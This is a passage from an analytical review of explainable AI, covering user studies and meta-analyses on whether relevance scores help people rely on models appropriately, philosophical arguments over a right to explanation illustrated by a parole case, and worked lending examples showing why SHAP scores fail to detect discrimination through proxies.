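Relevance scores made participants more accurate when the model was right, but reduced their accuracy by at least as much when it was wrong. Seeing similar cases helped them about as much when the model was right and did almost no harm when it was wrong. Participants who saw similar cases were more accurate than they were alone, and more accurate than the model alone, which was right in 62.5% of the cases they judged.

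Participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest why. Some said the coloured highlights drew their eyes away from the biography, and one complained that the highlights made them "think less". The similar cases left people freer to form their own view first, and could also expose a weakness in the model. When participants had answered correctly on their own and then saw a wrong prediction, they kept their answer 13 times out of 15 if the model had also been wrong about both similar people. They kept it only 7 times out of 13 if the model had been right about both.

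A similar case shows the user how the model performed on a comparable person, while a relevance score describes only how the model reached its prediction. Chen and colleagues point out that people can catch an error using relevance scores only by comparing them with their own correct understanding of how the features relate to the answer, which many participants lacked. A participant who knew that truck drivers can earn good money confidently overruled the model, but people who knew little about an occupation tended to defer to the model.

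The study also shows how easily overall accuracy can mislead. The model was right for 81% of people in the wider income data, but Chen and colleagues deliberately included many of its mistakes in the study. If participants had behaved the same way on an ordinary mix of cases, relevance scores would have appeared to raise their accuracy on incomes from about 67% to 73%, but they would still have done worse than someone who accepted every prediction.

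Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory, and their sample of 26 people is small. No participant saw the model's predictions without an explanation, so the losses on wrong predictions might have come from the predictions themselves, with the relevance scores adding little.

#### A larger study that partly disagrees

Casolin and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 274 people. One group received the model's advice alone, and the others also received relevance scores, similar cases or both. No style of explanation improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the model's predictions easier to interpret.

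Relevance scores did not help in either study, but the results for examples differed. Casolin and colleagues had wondered whether the benefits in the earlier study depended on thinking aloud, which may have forced participants to study the examples carefully. Another possibility is that people use examples as a shortcut for deciding whether to trust the model. A bird identification experiment that Casolin and colleagues cite suggests this, because examples that conflicted with the model's advice were particularly deceptive. The shortcut works only when the examples happen to expose the model's mistakes.

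Casolin and colleagues give better evidence on whether examples improve on advice alone, because they tested more people and included the right comparison, but Chen and colleagues give better evidence on how people reason when they do look closely.

Other results are mixed. Max Schemmer and colleagues found that relevance scores made people more likely to switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, without significantly changing how often they resisted wrong advice. That would at least partly pass the test. But Federico Cabitza and colleagues reanalysed four of their own studies and found that wrong advice misled people more easily when they had explanations.

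### Combining the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better on average than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference to either comparison. They suggest that researchers focus on something other than explanations.

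Explanations may still help in some cases. The results varied enormously between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few studies to check whether explanations work with some kinds of AI and not others. They also measured how well people performed rather than how much they relied on the AI. If explanations led people to follow more right predictions but also more wrong ones, average performance could stay the same, as Bansal and colleagues found.

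How good people were at the task mattered much more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination of the two did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it.

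The other large synthesis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), covers trust itself. It screened 1,305 studies, analysed 90, and found a correlation of about 0.20 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22 in the more conservative of its two models). Explainability therefore accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared).

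Explanations and trust are weakly correlated. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the pooled figure does not separate trust in right predictions from trust in wrong ones. Atf and Lewis also describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed explanations, but they trusted the tool largely because they knew that researchers had built it rather than a company seeking profit.

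### Trust in an unfavourable court ruling

Greater trust can harm the people who feel it. In November 2026, University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin publicised an experiment in which 859 British adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with help from AI. According to ResponseSource's press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, one group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

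| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The researchers present this as a way for courts to strengthen trust and legitimacy. They attribute most of the effect to respect, since people who received an explanation felt that the court took them seriously. The earlier article *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, similarly reports that people saw AI judges as less fair than human judges, but that making the AI's decisions more interpretable narrowed the gap.

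Everyone may benefit when a litigant accepts a correct ruling, but a litigant has to appeal to get a wrong one reversed. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly. If half of each group appeals, 50 of the wrong rulings reach a higher court. If explanations cut the appeal rate to 40% for everyone, only 40 do. Courts would hear 90 fewer appeals from people who had rightly lost, but ten more people would have to live with a mistake. The experiment measured intentions in an imagined case, so the size of the effect in a real court is unknown.

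Explaining how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining how it reached its recommendation. A general account of the system gives a litigant little reason to think it was right in their case, so much of the extra trust seems to have had little to do with the merits of the ruling. Researchers could test whether explanations help people trust the right rulings by giving some participants a sound explanation and others one that exposes an error, such as the use of someone else's conviction. If explanations do help, appeals should fall in the first group and rise in the second.

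People's trust also depends on whether a decision favours them. In an online experiment with 929 people, Pfeuffer, a psychologist, varied how transparent an AI system was and whether its decision favoured the participant. A favourable outcome was the strongest predictor of trust and perceived fairness. If an institution judged its explanations by how much recipients trusted it, it would partly be measuring how many of them got the decision they wanted.

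Such an institution would also have an incentive to choose the explanation that reassures people most. Atf and Lewis repeat a distinction between "trust enforcement", which uses selected information to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. A bank that tested several explanations on declined applicants and kept the one that produced the fewest complaints would be practising trust enforcement, even if that explanation were entirely true.

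### When checking is cheap

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people overrely on a model because they weigh the effort of checking an answer against the risk of accepting a wrong one. If the explanation takes longer to work through than the task itself, a sensible person may ignore it and accept the model's answer. One early account instead attributed overreliance to the mere presence of an explanation, which was thought to make people defer to the model.

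Casolin and colleagues summarise five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they were easier to understand, and people engaged with them more often when better performance earned a larger reward. The main task was finding the way out of a maze. Solving a large maze takes time, but a person can easily trace a highlighted route and notice if it runs through a wall.

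Making people think before they accept advice can also help. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues used delays and other techniques to do this. People relied on the advice more appropriately but liked the system less. An employer that chose software based on staff preferences might therefore reject the version that helped staff most.

Ease of checking also explains why the husky experiment worked so well. The students could quickly see that the explanation had highlighted snow, and they already knew that snow is not part of a wolf. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, people could read every coefficient without learning whether a particular flat was worth the predicted price.

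Relevance scores for a loan application are usually more like the coefficients. To check a score of −0.3 for debt, the officer would have to know how much that debt raises the chance of default for someone in the applicant's position, and an officer who knew that would hardly need the model. The list can still help with some mistakes. If it shows that a debt of £200,000 counted most against the applicant, the officer can compare the figure with the applicant's bank statement and find an extra zero. It is much less likely to help an applicant whose figures are correct and who would have repaid the loan.

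## Fairness and the claim that people are owed reasons

Even if explanations do little to help loan officers decide well, an applicant may be entitled to one. Many people feel it is unfair to refuse someone a loan, or parole, without telling them why. But "unfair" can refer to several complaints, and an explanation does not address all of them.

### Outcomes, procedures, communication and perceptions

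In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules that people use to judge whether a procedure is fair. The procedure should treat people consistently, keep out the decider's prejudices and self-interest, rely on accurate information, offer a way to correct mistakes, take account of everyone it affects, and respect ordinary ethical standards. Jason Colquitt's 2001 questionnaire for measuring fairness has separate questions about outcomes, procedures and communication. The communication questions include whether the people in charge were candid and explained their procedures reasonably. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) applies Colquitt's distinctions to decisions made with AI.

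A decision can be fair in one of these ways and unfair in another. A parole board that tossed a coin for every prisoner would release men and women at the same rate, which satisfies demographic parity, but it would ignore everything it knew about them. A board that refused a prisoner parole because of their religion, and candidly told them so, would have communicated well, but its procedure would be unfair. A model can also treat groups unequally and still give them favourable decisions at equal rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how a model might favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out.

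Leventhal and Colquitt studied what people perceive as fair, which is different from what is fair. In the court experiment described earlier, an explanation made people less inclined to appeal, whether or not the ruling deserved their acceptance. Deck and colleagues also quote a finding that explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people understand that a distribution was biased. Those explanations worked, even though they left people less satisfied.

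### Two arguments from fairness

One argument for explanations is that they help people find unfairness in a model's outcomes or procedure. Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles that link explanations to fairness and found many of the claims vague. Some writers treat explanation as necessary for fairness (Deck and colleagues quote Leslie's guide as an example), and others treat it as sufficient. Both claims have counterexamples. An auditor can compare a model's error rates for men and women without knowing why it makes any prediction, and a model that everyone understands perfectly may still be unfair. An explanation is useful for finding unfairness only if it reveals something that other checks would miss.

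The other argument is that an unexplained decision wrongs the person it affects, even if the outcome is fair and nobody discriminated, so an audit that finds no bias does not resolve the complaint.

Suppose a prisoner applies for parole. The parole board uses a neural model to predict whether people will commit a serious offence within two years of release. Thorough tests have shown that the model is very accurate and makes mistakes equally often for every racial group and for both sexes. It rates this prisoner as high-risk, and the board refuses parole. Nobody on the board or at the company that built the model can say why the model gave the prisoner that rating.

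If explanations are only a tool for finding bias, the prisoner has little to complain about, since the case assumes there is none. The prisoner could still object that even a very accurate model is sometimes wrong, and that an explanation might have exposed a mistake. But anyone who thinks the board wronged the prisoner even if the prediction was right needs the other argument, that people are owed reasons. Philosophers have defended it in several ways, and they disagree about what the board should have told the prisoner.

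### Planning and speaking for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. is executed without ever learning the charge against him. Because nobody will tell him the rules, he can neither obey them nor show that he has not broken them. Vredenburgh sees a milder version of K.'s situation in Washington, D.C., where the school system used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify evaluating people by a measure they could not explain.

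Vredenburgh argues that such people can no longer engage in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning their conduct around them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Her argument has four steps.

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. An institution that has power over people who cannot reasonably avoid it is legitimate and fair only if they can engage in informed self-advocacy.
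3. Opaque decisions threaten this ability, and explanations are necessary to protect it.
4. Institutions can provide these explanations at a tolerable cost.

She concludes that people have a right to explanation. Her argument applies beyond AI, since a bureaucracy with secret or incomprehensible rules can be as opaque as a neural model.

Vredenburgh defends the third step against the objection that people need only evidence of unfairness, which an audit can supply. The defence uses the case of Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for a series of low-skill jobs after taking personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people with the same evidence and no lawyer in the family would not have known what to do with it. Similarly, an applicant who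 learns that an employer rejected them because of their credit score is unlikely to know that the employer used the score as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is doubtful whether credit scores measure trustworthiness. To challenge the decision, the applicant needs to know why the employer thought the score was relevant.

The fourth step faces a dilemma because a simple explanation may leave out what people need to know, while a detailed one may be too hard for them to use. Tailoring explanations to each person would be very expensive. Vredenburgh therefore asks institutions to describe their rules at a high level and to provide free experts who help people use the description. She supports this with the example of an Australian system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits, which spread each person's annual income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who earned A$26,000 in the first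 half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while claiming benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the general method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without a detailed account of their own case.

This works less well for neural models, which have no such simple rule to publish. Vredenburgh relies on techniques that approximate a complex model with simpler rules, and calls these explanations "both possible and cheap". But they may be unfaithful to the model, as the research on relevance scores shows, and she agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful. When only a rough description is possible, she thinks whether it is enough depends on what is at stake. A more abstract explanation may be enough when an institution distributes important benefits, but an institution that distributes serious harms or entitlements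 must not use an opaque procedure that gives people no opportunity to understand how to conform to its rules.

Refusing parole keeps someone locked up, and punishment is one of Vredenburgh's main examples of power that is legitimate only if people had the chance to avoid it. On her account, the board probably should not use this model, though a government might call parole a benefit because the original sentence already allows the prisoner's detention.

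To satisfy her, the board would have to state its rule, give its reasons for the rule, and say what generally helps people stay out of trouble after release, such as completing drug treatment. This last item describes what causes reoffending rather than what causes the model's rating, so it helps the prisoner plan only if the model roughly follows the published rule. Otherwise, the prisoner might complete the treatment and receive the same rating. Planning also cannot change facts such as the prisoner's age at first conviction, but a prisoner who knew that these facts count could argue that they should not.

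### Reasons that everyone could accept

In a 2018 article on algorithmic accountability, Reuben Binns appeals to public reason, an idea closely associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People in a free society disagree deeply about religion and morality, but they have to live under common rules. Defenders of public reason therefore hold that those who exercise power should justify it with reasons that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their other beliefs.

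This idea applies to models because they embody judgements that people can reasonably dispute, including what to predict, what counts as evidence and which mistakes are worse. Suppose a model accurately rates each of 100 prisoners as having a 30% chance of committing a serious offence within two years if released. If the board refuses to release any of them, it keeps in prison about 30 people who would have committed such an offence and about 70 who would not. More accurate data cannot settle whether that is acceptable. Binns concludes that institutions using such models must be able to justify the results to the people affected in terms those people could reasonably accept.

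It is less clear whether the parole board fails this test. The board could say that it is protecting the public, uses the most accurate method available, and has weighed the harm of needless detention against the harm of new crimes. A reasonable prisoner might accept this as a justification for the policy, even though nobody knows what produced their rating.

The prisoner could reply that the justification must also cover the grounds of the rating. The model might have relied on their childhood in care, or on the fact that their family never visits. Either could be a good predictor without causing racial or sexual bias, but many reasonable people would reject it as a reason to keep someone in prison. A board that does not know the model's grounds cannot rule out that the rating relied on such a fact. The prisoner's reading of public reason seems better when someone's liberty is at stake,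 because predictive accuracy alone does not make a fact about a person an acceptable ground for detaining them.

Vredenburgh asks for less than a public justification. She requires the institution to state its rule and give some information about why the rule is appropriate. A prisoner could use that information to argue that the rule is unreasonable.

### Power that the public can check

Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* starts from the power of institutions rather than the interests of individuals. Its argument has three steps.

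1. Using power for good ends is not normally enough to make it permissible. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it, which in his view comes from the authorisation of the political community.
2. Neither condition is met unless reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether it is met.
3. They can find this out only if the powerful can explain how they make their decisions.

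To support the second step, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. One of them then orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. The constable cannot prove the appointment, so it is doubtful that the passer-by has any reason to obey. Lazar concludes that the town has tried and failed to give its constables authority.

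Lazar denies that a justification can replace an explanation. A justification for refusing parole shows that the decision was right, but it does not show how the board reached it or whether anyone had authorised the board to decide that way. The public may need explanations most when a decision was not justified.

Institutions owe explanations partly to the people whose freedom a decision restricts, but mainly to the political community. They therefore need not explain every decision, as long as they can explain their systems when asked. If full disclosure would help people game a system, institutions can explain it to the public's representatives instead. Lazar wants institutions to be able to show which rules they applied, what data they used, who authorised the system, whether small changes to the input would reverse its decisions, and whether it responds to features that matter. He compares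 the evidence a model uses with evidence in a criminal trial, where some facts are inadmissible even though they bear on the truth.

The parole board could provide much of this by publishing its legal authority, its threshold for refusing parole, the source of the training data and the results of its tests. It could also check whether trivial changes to a prisoner's file would alter the rating. But it could not show that the model responds to the right features. Lazar says legitimacy comes in degrees, so he could count the board as partly legitimate.

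His account fits less well than Vredenburgh's with the feeling that the prisoner has been wronged. Under his account, a board could fulfil most of its duty in a closed meeting with members of parliament and still tell the prisoner almost nothing.

The third step is also too strong in places. Lazar claims that people who do not know how a decision is made must assume a substantial chance that the process is unreliable. But a good test record can reduce that chance, as it does for medicines whose mechanism nobody understands. He replies that medicine has advantages because doctors can check results in trials, patients have reasons to trust them, and both want the patient to recover. Parole lacks at least two of these advantages. A board cannot observe how the prisoners it refuses would have behaved if released, and it may want to avoid public blame more than it wants to release a low-risk prisoner.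 So although a thought experiment can assume that the board knows its model is accurate, a real board would find this much harder to establish.

### What the parole board would have to say

| Version | Who is wronged | What the board must be able to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The prisoner | Its rule, its reasons for the rule, and what generally helps people avoid reoffending |
| Binns | The prisoner | A justification of its use of the model that all reasonable people could accept |
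| Lazar | Mainly the public | Its rule, its evidence and authority, and grounds for thinking that the model is robust and responds to relevant features |

Suppose the board instead sends the prisoner a list of relevance scores: age at first conviction +0.20, number of convictions +0.15, stable address −0.05. Positive scores raise the predicted risk. Even if the list is faithful, it does not include the board's reasons for refusing parole at this level of risk rather than a higher one, or for counting something the prisoner did at 14 against them at 40. The board might answer that people who offend young are more likely to reoffend, and that public safety justifies detaining them for longer even though they cannot change their past. The prisoner could then dispute that justification, which nobody can calculate from the model because it is the board's reason for its policy.

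Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, similarly warn that explanations of individual outputs could mislead the public about the "normative features of a model". They propose that institutions explain what goals the model serves and measure how far it achieves them.

An institution's stated reasons are not enough either. The board could publish an admirable rule about treatment and good behaviour while its model relied on something else, so the prisoner, or someone acting for them, also needs evidence that the model follows the rule. Relevance scores might provide some of it, but the earlier findings suggest that direct tests would usually be more reliable.

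A right to explanation can also be based on trust and informed consent, as Kim and Routledge argue in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*. They reject the view that consent is a single, completed transaction. If a customer agrees to share their data and the company later finds a new use for it, the customer may have a claim to know what the company is doing. This argument suits companies better than parole boards, because a prisoner has given no such consent.

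### Whether there is a right at all

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases. They consider a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole decision-making system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to secure what people need.

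The parole case illustrates each of these objections. If the prisoner could have a new hearing before people who ignored the model, an explanation of its rating might be unnecessary. If nobody can give a faithful explanation, the prisoner cannot have a right to one, although they could still have a right to a decision made without the model. And if the aim is to prevent wrongful detention, the board might achieve more by spending money on lawyers or better tests than on explanations.

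Vredenburgh concedes that an explanation cannot overturn a decision if there is no appeals process, and that it is sometimes better to make a scarce good more widely available than to advise people on how to compete for it. But she adds that an appeals process does little good if people do not know whether they should appeal. The prisoner's new hearing would also have to rest on reasons, so the demand for an explanation would move from the model to the new panel.

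Karlan and Kugelberg accept that people sometimes need an explanation to detect an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. They also object that supporters of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable areas of science policy. This second objection is fair to raise against people who object only to machines, but it has less force against Vredenburgh, who applies her argument to any opaque institution that people cannot avoid.

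Explanations take time and effort to produce, which is another reason to limit the right. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues write in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) that society usually demands an explanation only if a decision affects someone else, there is some value in knowing whether it was mistaken, and there is reason to suspect a mistake. The parole decision clearly meets the first two conditions. It less obviously meets the third, since the tests found nothing wrong, though Doshi-Velez and colleagues also count distrust of a decision-maker with great power and the wrong incentives as a reason for suspicion. A strict version of the third condition would be hard on the prisoner, who cannot easily find signs of a mistake if the board tells them nothing.

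Some decisions need very little explanation. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) gives the example of a driver caught on camera running a red light, for whom a simple description of what happened is enough. The driver already knows the rule and the reason for it, and can compare the footage with their own memory, whereas the prisoner knows neither the rule the model follows nor the facts it relied on.

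These objections are strong against a right to have every automated decision explained, but weaker against a right limited to institutions that people cannot avoid and decisions that could seriously harm them. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that the ability to justify an algorithm's decisions matters more than transparency, including for people who want to challenge a decision or avoid a bad outcome. This view keeps much of the moral argument without requiring insight into the model, and is closer to Binns's position than to a rejection of all reason-giving.

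### Whether people meet the standard themselves

In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) trace regulators' interest in a right to explanation to the role of reason-giving in law. They see a persistent gap between what a meaningful right would require and what machine learning can deliver. People may also fall short of those requirements. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are.

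A parole board member might say that a prisoner showed no remorse when the prisoner's accent actually swayed the decision. The member may not be lying, since people are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues cite a review which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, despite their efforts to be impartial. They also quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young person than for someone unshaven. We accept explanations from people that refer to their beliefs and aims, without asking what their neurons did, and Zerilli and colleagues think comparable explanations should be enough for a model. They support some kind of right to explanation, but worry that demands to understand a model's inner workings will keep better tools out of use.

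Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes the double standard argument and restates it as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is open to doubt even if the first is true, because people and machines might both be too opaque, and machines might be easier to improve.

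Günther and Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022 with two arguments for a double standard. One is that explanations in terms of beliefs and aims sometimes leave out what matters. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor led the aircraft's automatic system to push its nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, and an explanation that the system "believed" the plane was climbing would leave that out. Engineers can look for such faults in an algorithm much more easily than in a brain. The other argument is that people choose how to design algorithms, which makes them more responsible for the results. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations can override.

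Their other argument is that some neural models have no "reasons" that people could state. A network that recognises dogs may depend on a complicated arithmetic combination of pixel values that matches no ordinary concept. An explanation method can approximate this combination in familiar terms, but it may be impossible to check whether the approximation is faithful.

The Boeing example is a good reason to require technical records that investigators can use after a failure. It does not obviously help the prisoner, who is not complaining that the model malfunctioned. The argument about models without reasons that can be stated applies more directly. If it is right, the board could not always give the prisoner the ordinary kind of reason that Zerilli and colleagues consider sufficient. But they could answer that the reasons people give for their own decisions may be just as unfaithful.

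Lazar avoids much of this dispute by asking for the institution's reasons rather than anyone's private motives. A parole board can show what evidence it used, what procedure it followed and whether it treated similar prisoners alike, without examining its members' minds. A stated reason can also be useful even when it does not fully describe the members' thinking. If the board says it refused parole because the prisoner had not completed treatment, the prisoner can complete it and hold the board to that reason at the next hearing.

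A board that uses a neural model could make the same kind of commitment by publishing a rule, giving its reasons for the rule, and promising to overrule the model whenever a rating departs from the rule. But if the model is more accurate because it has found patterns the rule leaves out, the board would lose some of that accuracy by overruling it.

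## Whether relevance scores reveal discrimination

A bank that promises to treat men and women alike cannot confirm that its model does so by checking that the relevance score for sex is zero for every applicant. Deck and colleagues cite published work in which researchers treat a low score for a protected attribute as a guarantee of demographic parity. Two invented lending models illustrate this mistake.

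### Two lending models

The first bank receives applications from 100 men and 100 women. It does not ask applicants their sex, but it does ask where they studied, and 60 of the women attended a women's college. The model declines those 60 women and approves everyone else. Sex is not an input, so it has no relevance score, yet the bank approves 100% of the men and 40% of the women.

This model approves 140 of the 200 applicants, so its average output is 0.7. Its output for a woman it declines is 0, and SHAP attributes the whole difference, −0.7, to her university. This explanation is faithful, but a loan officer who doesn't recognise the university's name would learn only that it counted against her.

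The second bank asks applicants their sex and uses it in its decisions. Men's credit scores are distributed symmetrically around 60 and women's around 50. The model approves men who score above 60 and women who score above 50, so half of each group gets a loan and demographic parity holds. But for everyone who scores between 50 and 60, the outcome depends on sex. A woman who scores 55 gets a loan and a man with the same score does not, and a relevance score computed by comparing them would attribute the whole difference in outcome to sex.

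A low relevance score for sex does not guarantee demographic parity, because other features can carry the same information. Demographic parity also does not require a low score, because a model may have to use sex to equalise approval rates between groups that differ in other respects.

The second bank's fairness is harder to judge. Perhaps a woman with a credit score of 50 is as likely to repay as a man with a score of 60, because women have had fewer chances to build a credit history. A single cut-off would then turn away women who were equally good risks. But if the scores mean the same thing for both sexes, the man with 55 has a reasonable complaint. The relevance score for sex would be identical in both cases. Deck and colleagues make a similar point about university admission tests, which wealthier applicants can afford to prepare for and retake, so the same mark may predict different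 things for different groups. They add that people who object to any use of a protected attribute assume that group differences come from personal choices and not from injustice.

### Criteria for a fair model

Demographic parity can conflict with other fairness criteria. Suppose that 80 of 100 men who apply for a loan would repay it, and 60 of 100 women would. A perfect model approves exactly those 140 people. It satisfies equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group. It also satisfies equalised odds, which extends the requirement to people who would not repay. But it approves 80% of the men and 60% of the women, so it violates demographic parity. To equalise the rates, the bank would have to lend to 20 women who would default, turn away 20 men who would repay, or do some of each.

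A better model would not remove the conflict. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications by Popoola and Sheppard (2026), cites proofs that demographic parity, equalised odds and calibration cannot all hold when groups differ in how often they repay. Calibration requires that a predicted 70% chance of repayment mean 70% in every group. Demographic parity is also easy to satisfy in pointless ways. Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020) observe in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* that a bank could achieve it by changing decisions at random.

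Another criterion, conditional demographic parity, compares only applicants who are alike in the features a bank may legitimately use. If the choice of university were such a feature, the first bank would pass, because it approves every applicant, man or woman, who did not attend a women's college. Somebody has to decide whether university is a legitimate ground for refusing a loan, because relevance scores don't show whether it is.

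American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) describes disparate treatment as using a protected attribute to make decisions, and disparate impact as disproportionate outcomes from a process that is neutral on its face. The second bank's model is a clear case of disparate treatment, even though approval rates are equal. The first bank's model has a disparate impact, since women's approval rate is 0.4 times men's and US hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

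A relevance score for sex bears mainly on disparate treatment. Even then, a bank can test for disparate treatment more directly by changing the sex on each application and running the model again.

### Proxies

When a bank leaves the protected attribute out of its model, researchers call this fairness through unawareness. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) judges this ineffective because other features can act as proxies for the attribute. A first name on a CV can reveal an applicant's gender, and so can a person's browsing history taken as a whole. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* calls a single revealing feature a simple proxy and a revealing combination of features a complex one. Complex proxies are harder to spot in a list of relevance scores, because each feature may look harmless on its own.

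Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) show in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* that it can matter little whether a model uses the protected attribute itself. They trained a model on census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, then compared it with a version whose output did not depend on sex. The score for sex fell to zero, but the two versions made the same prediction for more than 98% of the people in the test data, and the gap between men and women narrowed only from 0.193 to 0.184. The second version relied on marital status and family relationship instead, so the scores for those attributes rose.

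In the simple case of a linear model with independent features, a zero coefficient for sex means that the outputs for men and women have the same distribution. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the model is still linear but the features are dependent. The protected feature is the square of another feature, and the model uses only that other feature. The protected feature's Shapley values are all zero, but this cannot establish demographic parity, because the feature the model uses determines the protected one.

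People need background knowledge to recognise a proxy, and *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI* (2025) includes this knowledge in its definition of proxy discrimination. An explanation counts as a factor in proxy discrimination if it does not mention the protected attribute, but all the real people it applies to share that attribute. For example, the definition covers an explanation that an applicant was declined because she attended a women's college. It is strict enough to exclude a postcode where nine in ten residents belong to one racial group.

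Hickey and colleagues, who worked at the credit-reporting company Experian, propose that an outside auditor train a second model to predict the bank's outputs, with sex as one of its inputs. If sex has the same average SHAP score for men and women in the auditor's model, they call the bank's model "explicably fair". This can detect proxies, but the result depends on which other inputs the auditor includes. For the first bank, an auditor who used sex alone would find average scores of 0.3 for men and −0.3 for women, a difference exactly equal to the gap in approval rates. An auditor who also included university would find that university predicts every decision, so sex would score zero and the bank would pass. Hickey and colleagues concede that their definition does not guarantee statistical fairness.

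A developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations make it look fair, so a reassuring list of relevance scores is weak evidence when it comes from an interested party.

### Seven claims about explanations and fairness

Deck and colleagues sorted the claims in their 175 articles, published from 2016 onwards, into seven types and raised objections to each.

| Claim about explanations | Main objection |
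|---|---|
| They make models fair, in some general sense | Kinds of fairness conflict, and people can check some of them without explanations |
| They let people check a model against a formal criterion | A low score for a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity |
| They show where unfairness comes from | The answer rests on a definition of fairness, and sometimes on causal assumptions, that researchers leave unstated |
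| They help developers reduce unfairness | Removing information about a group can make a model worse for that group |
| They help auditors and decision subjects judge fairness | Auditors may not need them, and suppliers have an incentive to choose explanations that reveal little |
| They make people see a model as fairer | People should see a model as fair only if it is, and empty explanations can also reassure them |
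| They let users correct decisions by their own standards of fairness | LIME and SHAP indicate whether a model uses a protected attribute, which is an unreliable sign of unfairness |

The objection to the second claim is mathematical, and the two lending models are enough to establish it. The objection to the third is less damaging, because researchers can state their definition and assumptions. Deck and colleagues illustrate the fourth objection with hate speech detection software. Abusive language differs by target, so a model that cannot take the target into account may learn the patterns of abuse against the largest group and miss abuse of the others.

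The last claim is about how people behave. A loan officer who sees why a biased model declined a woman's loan application might overrule the model, and experiments can test whether people do this.

### What people do with explanations of biased models

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a model much like the first bank's. The researchers asked 350 Americans to judge whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The applications came from the lending website Prosper, whose records do not include sex, so the researchers assigned it. They did this so that 60% of the "men" and 40% of the "women" had repaid on time, then trained simple models on this data.

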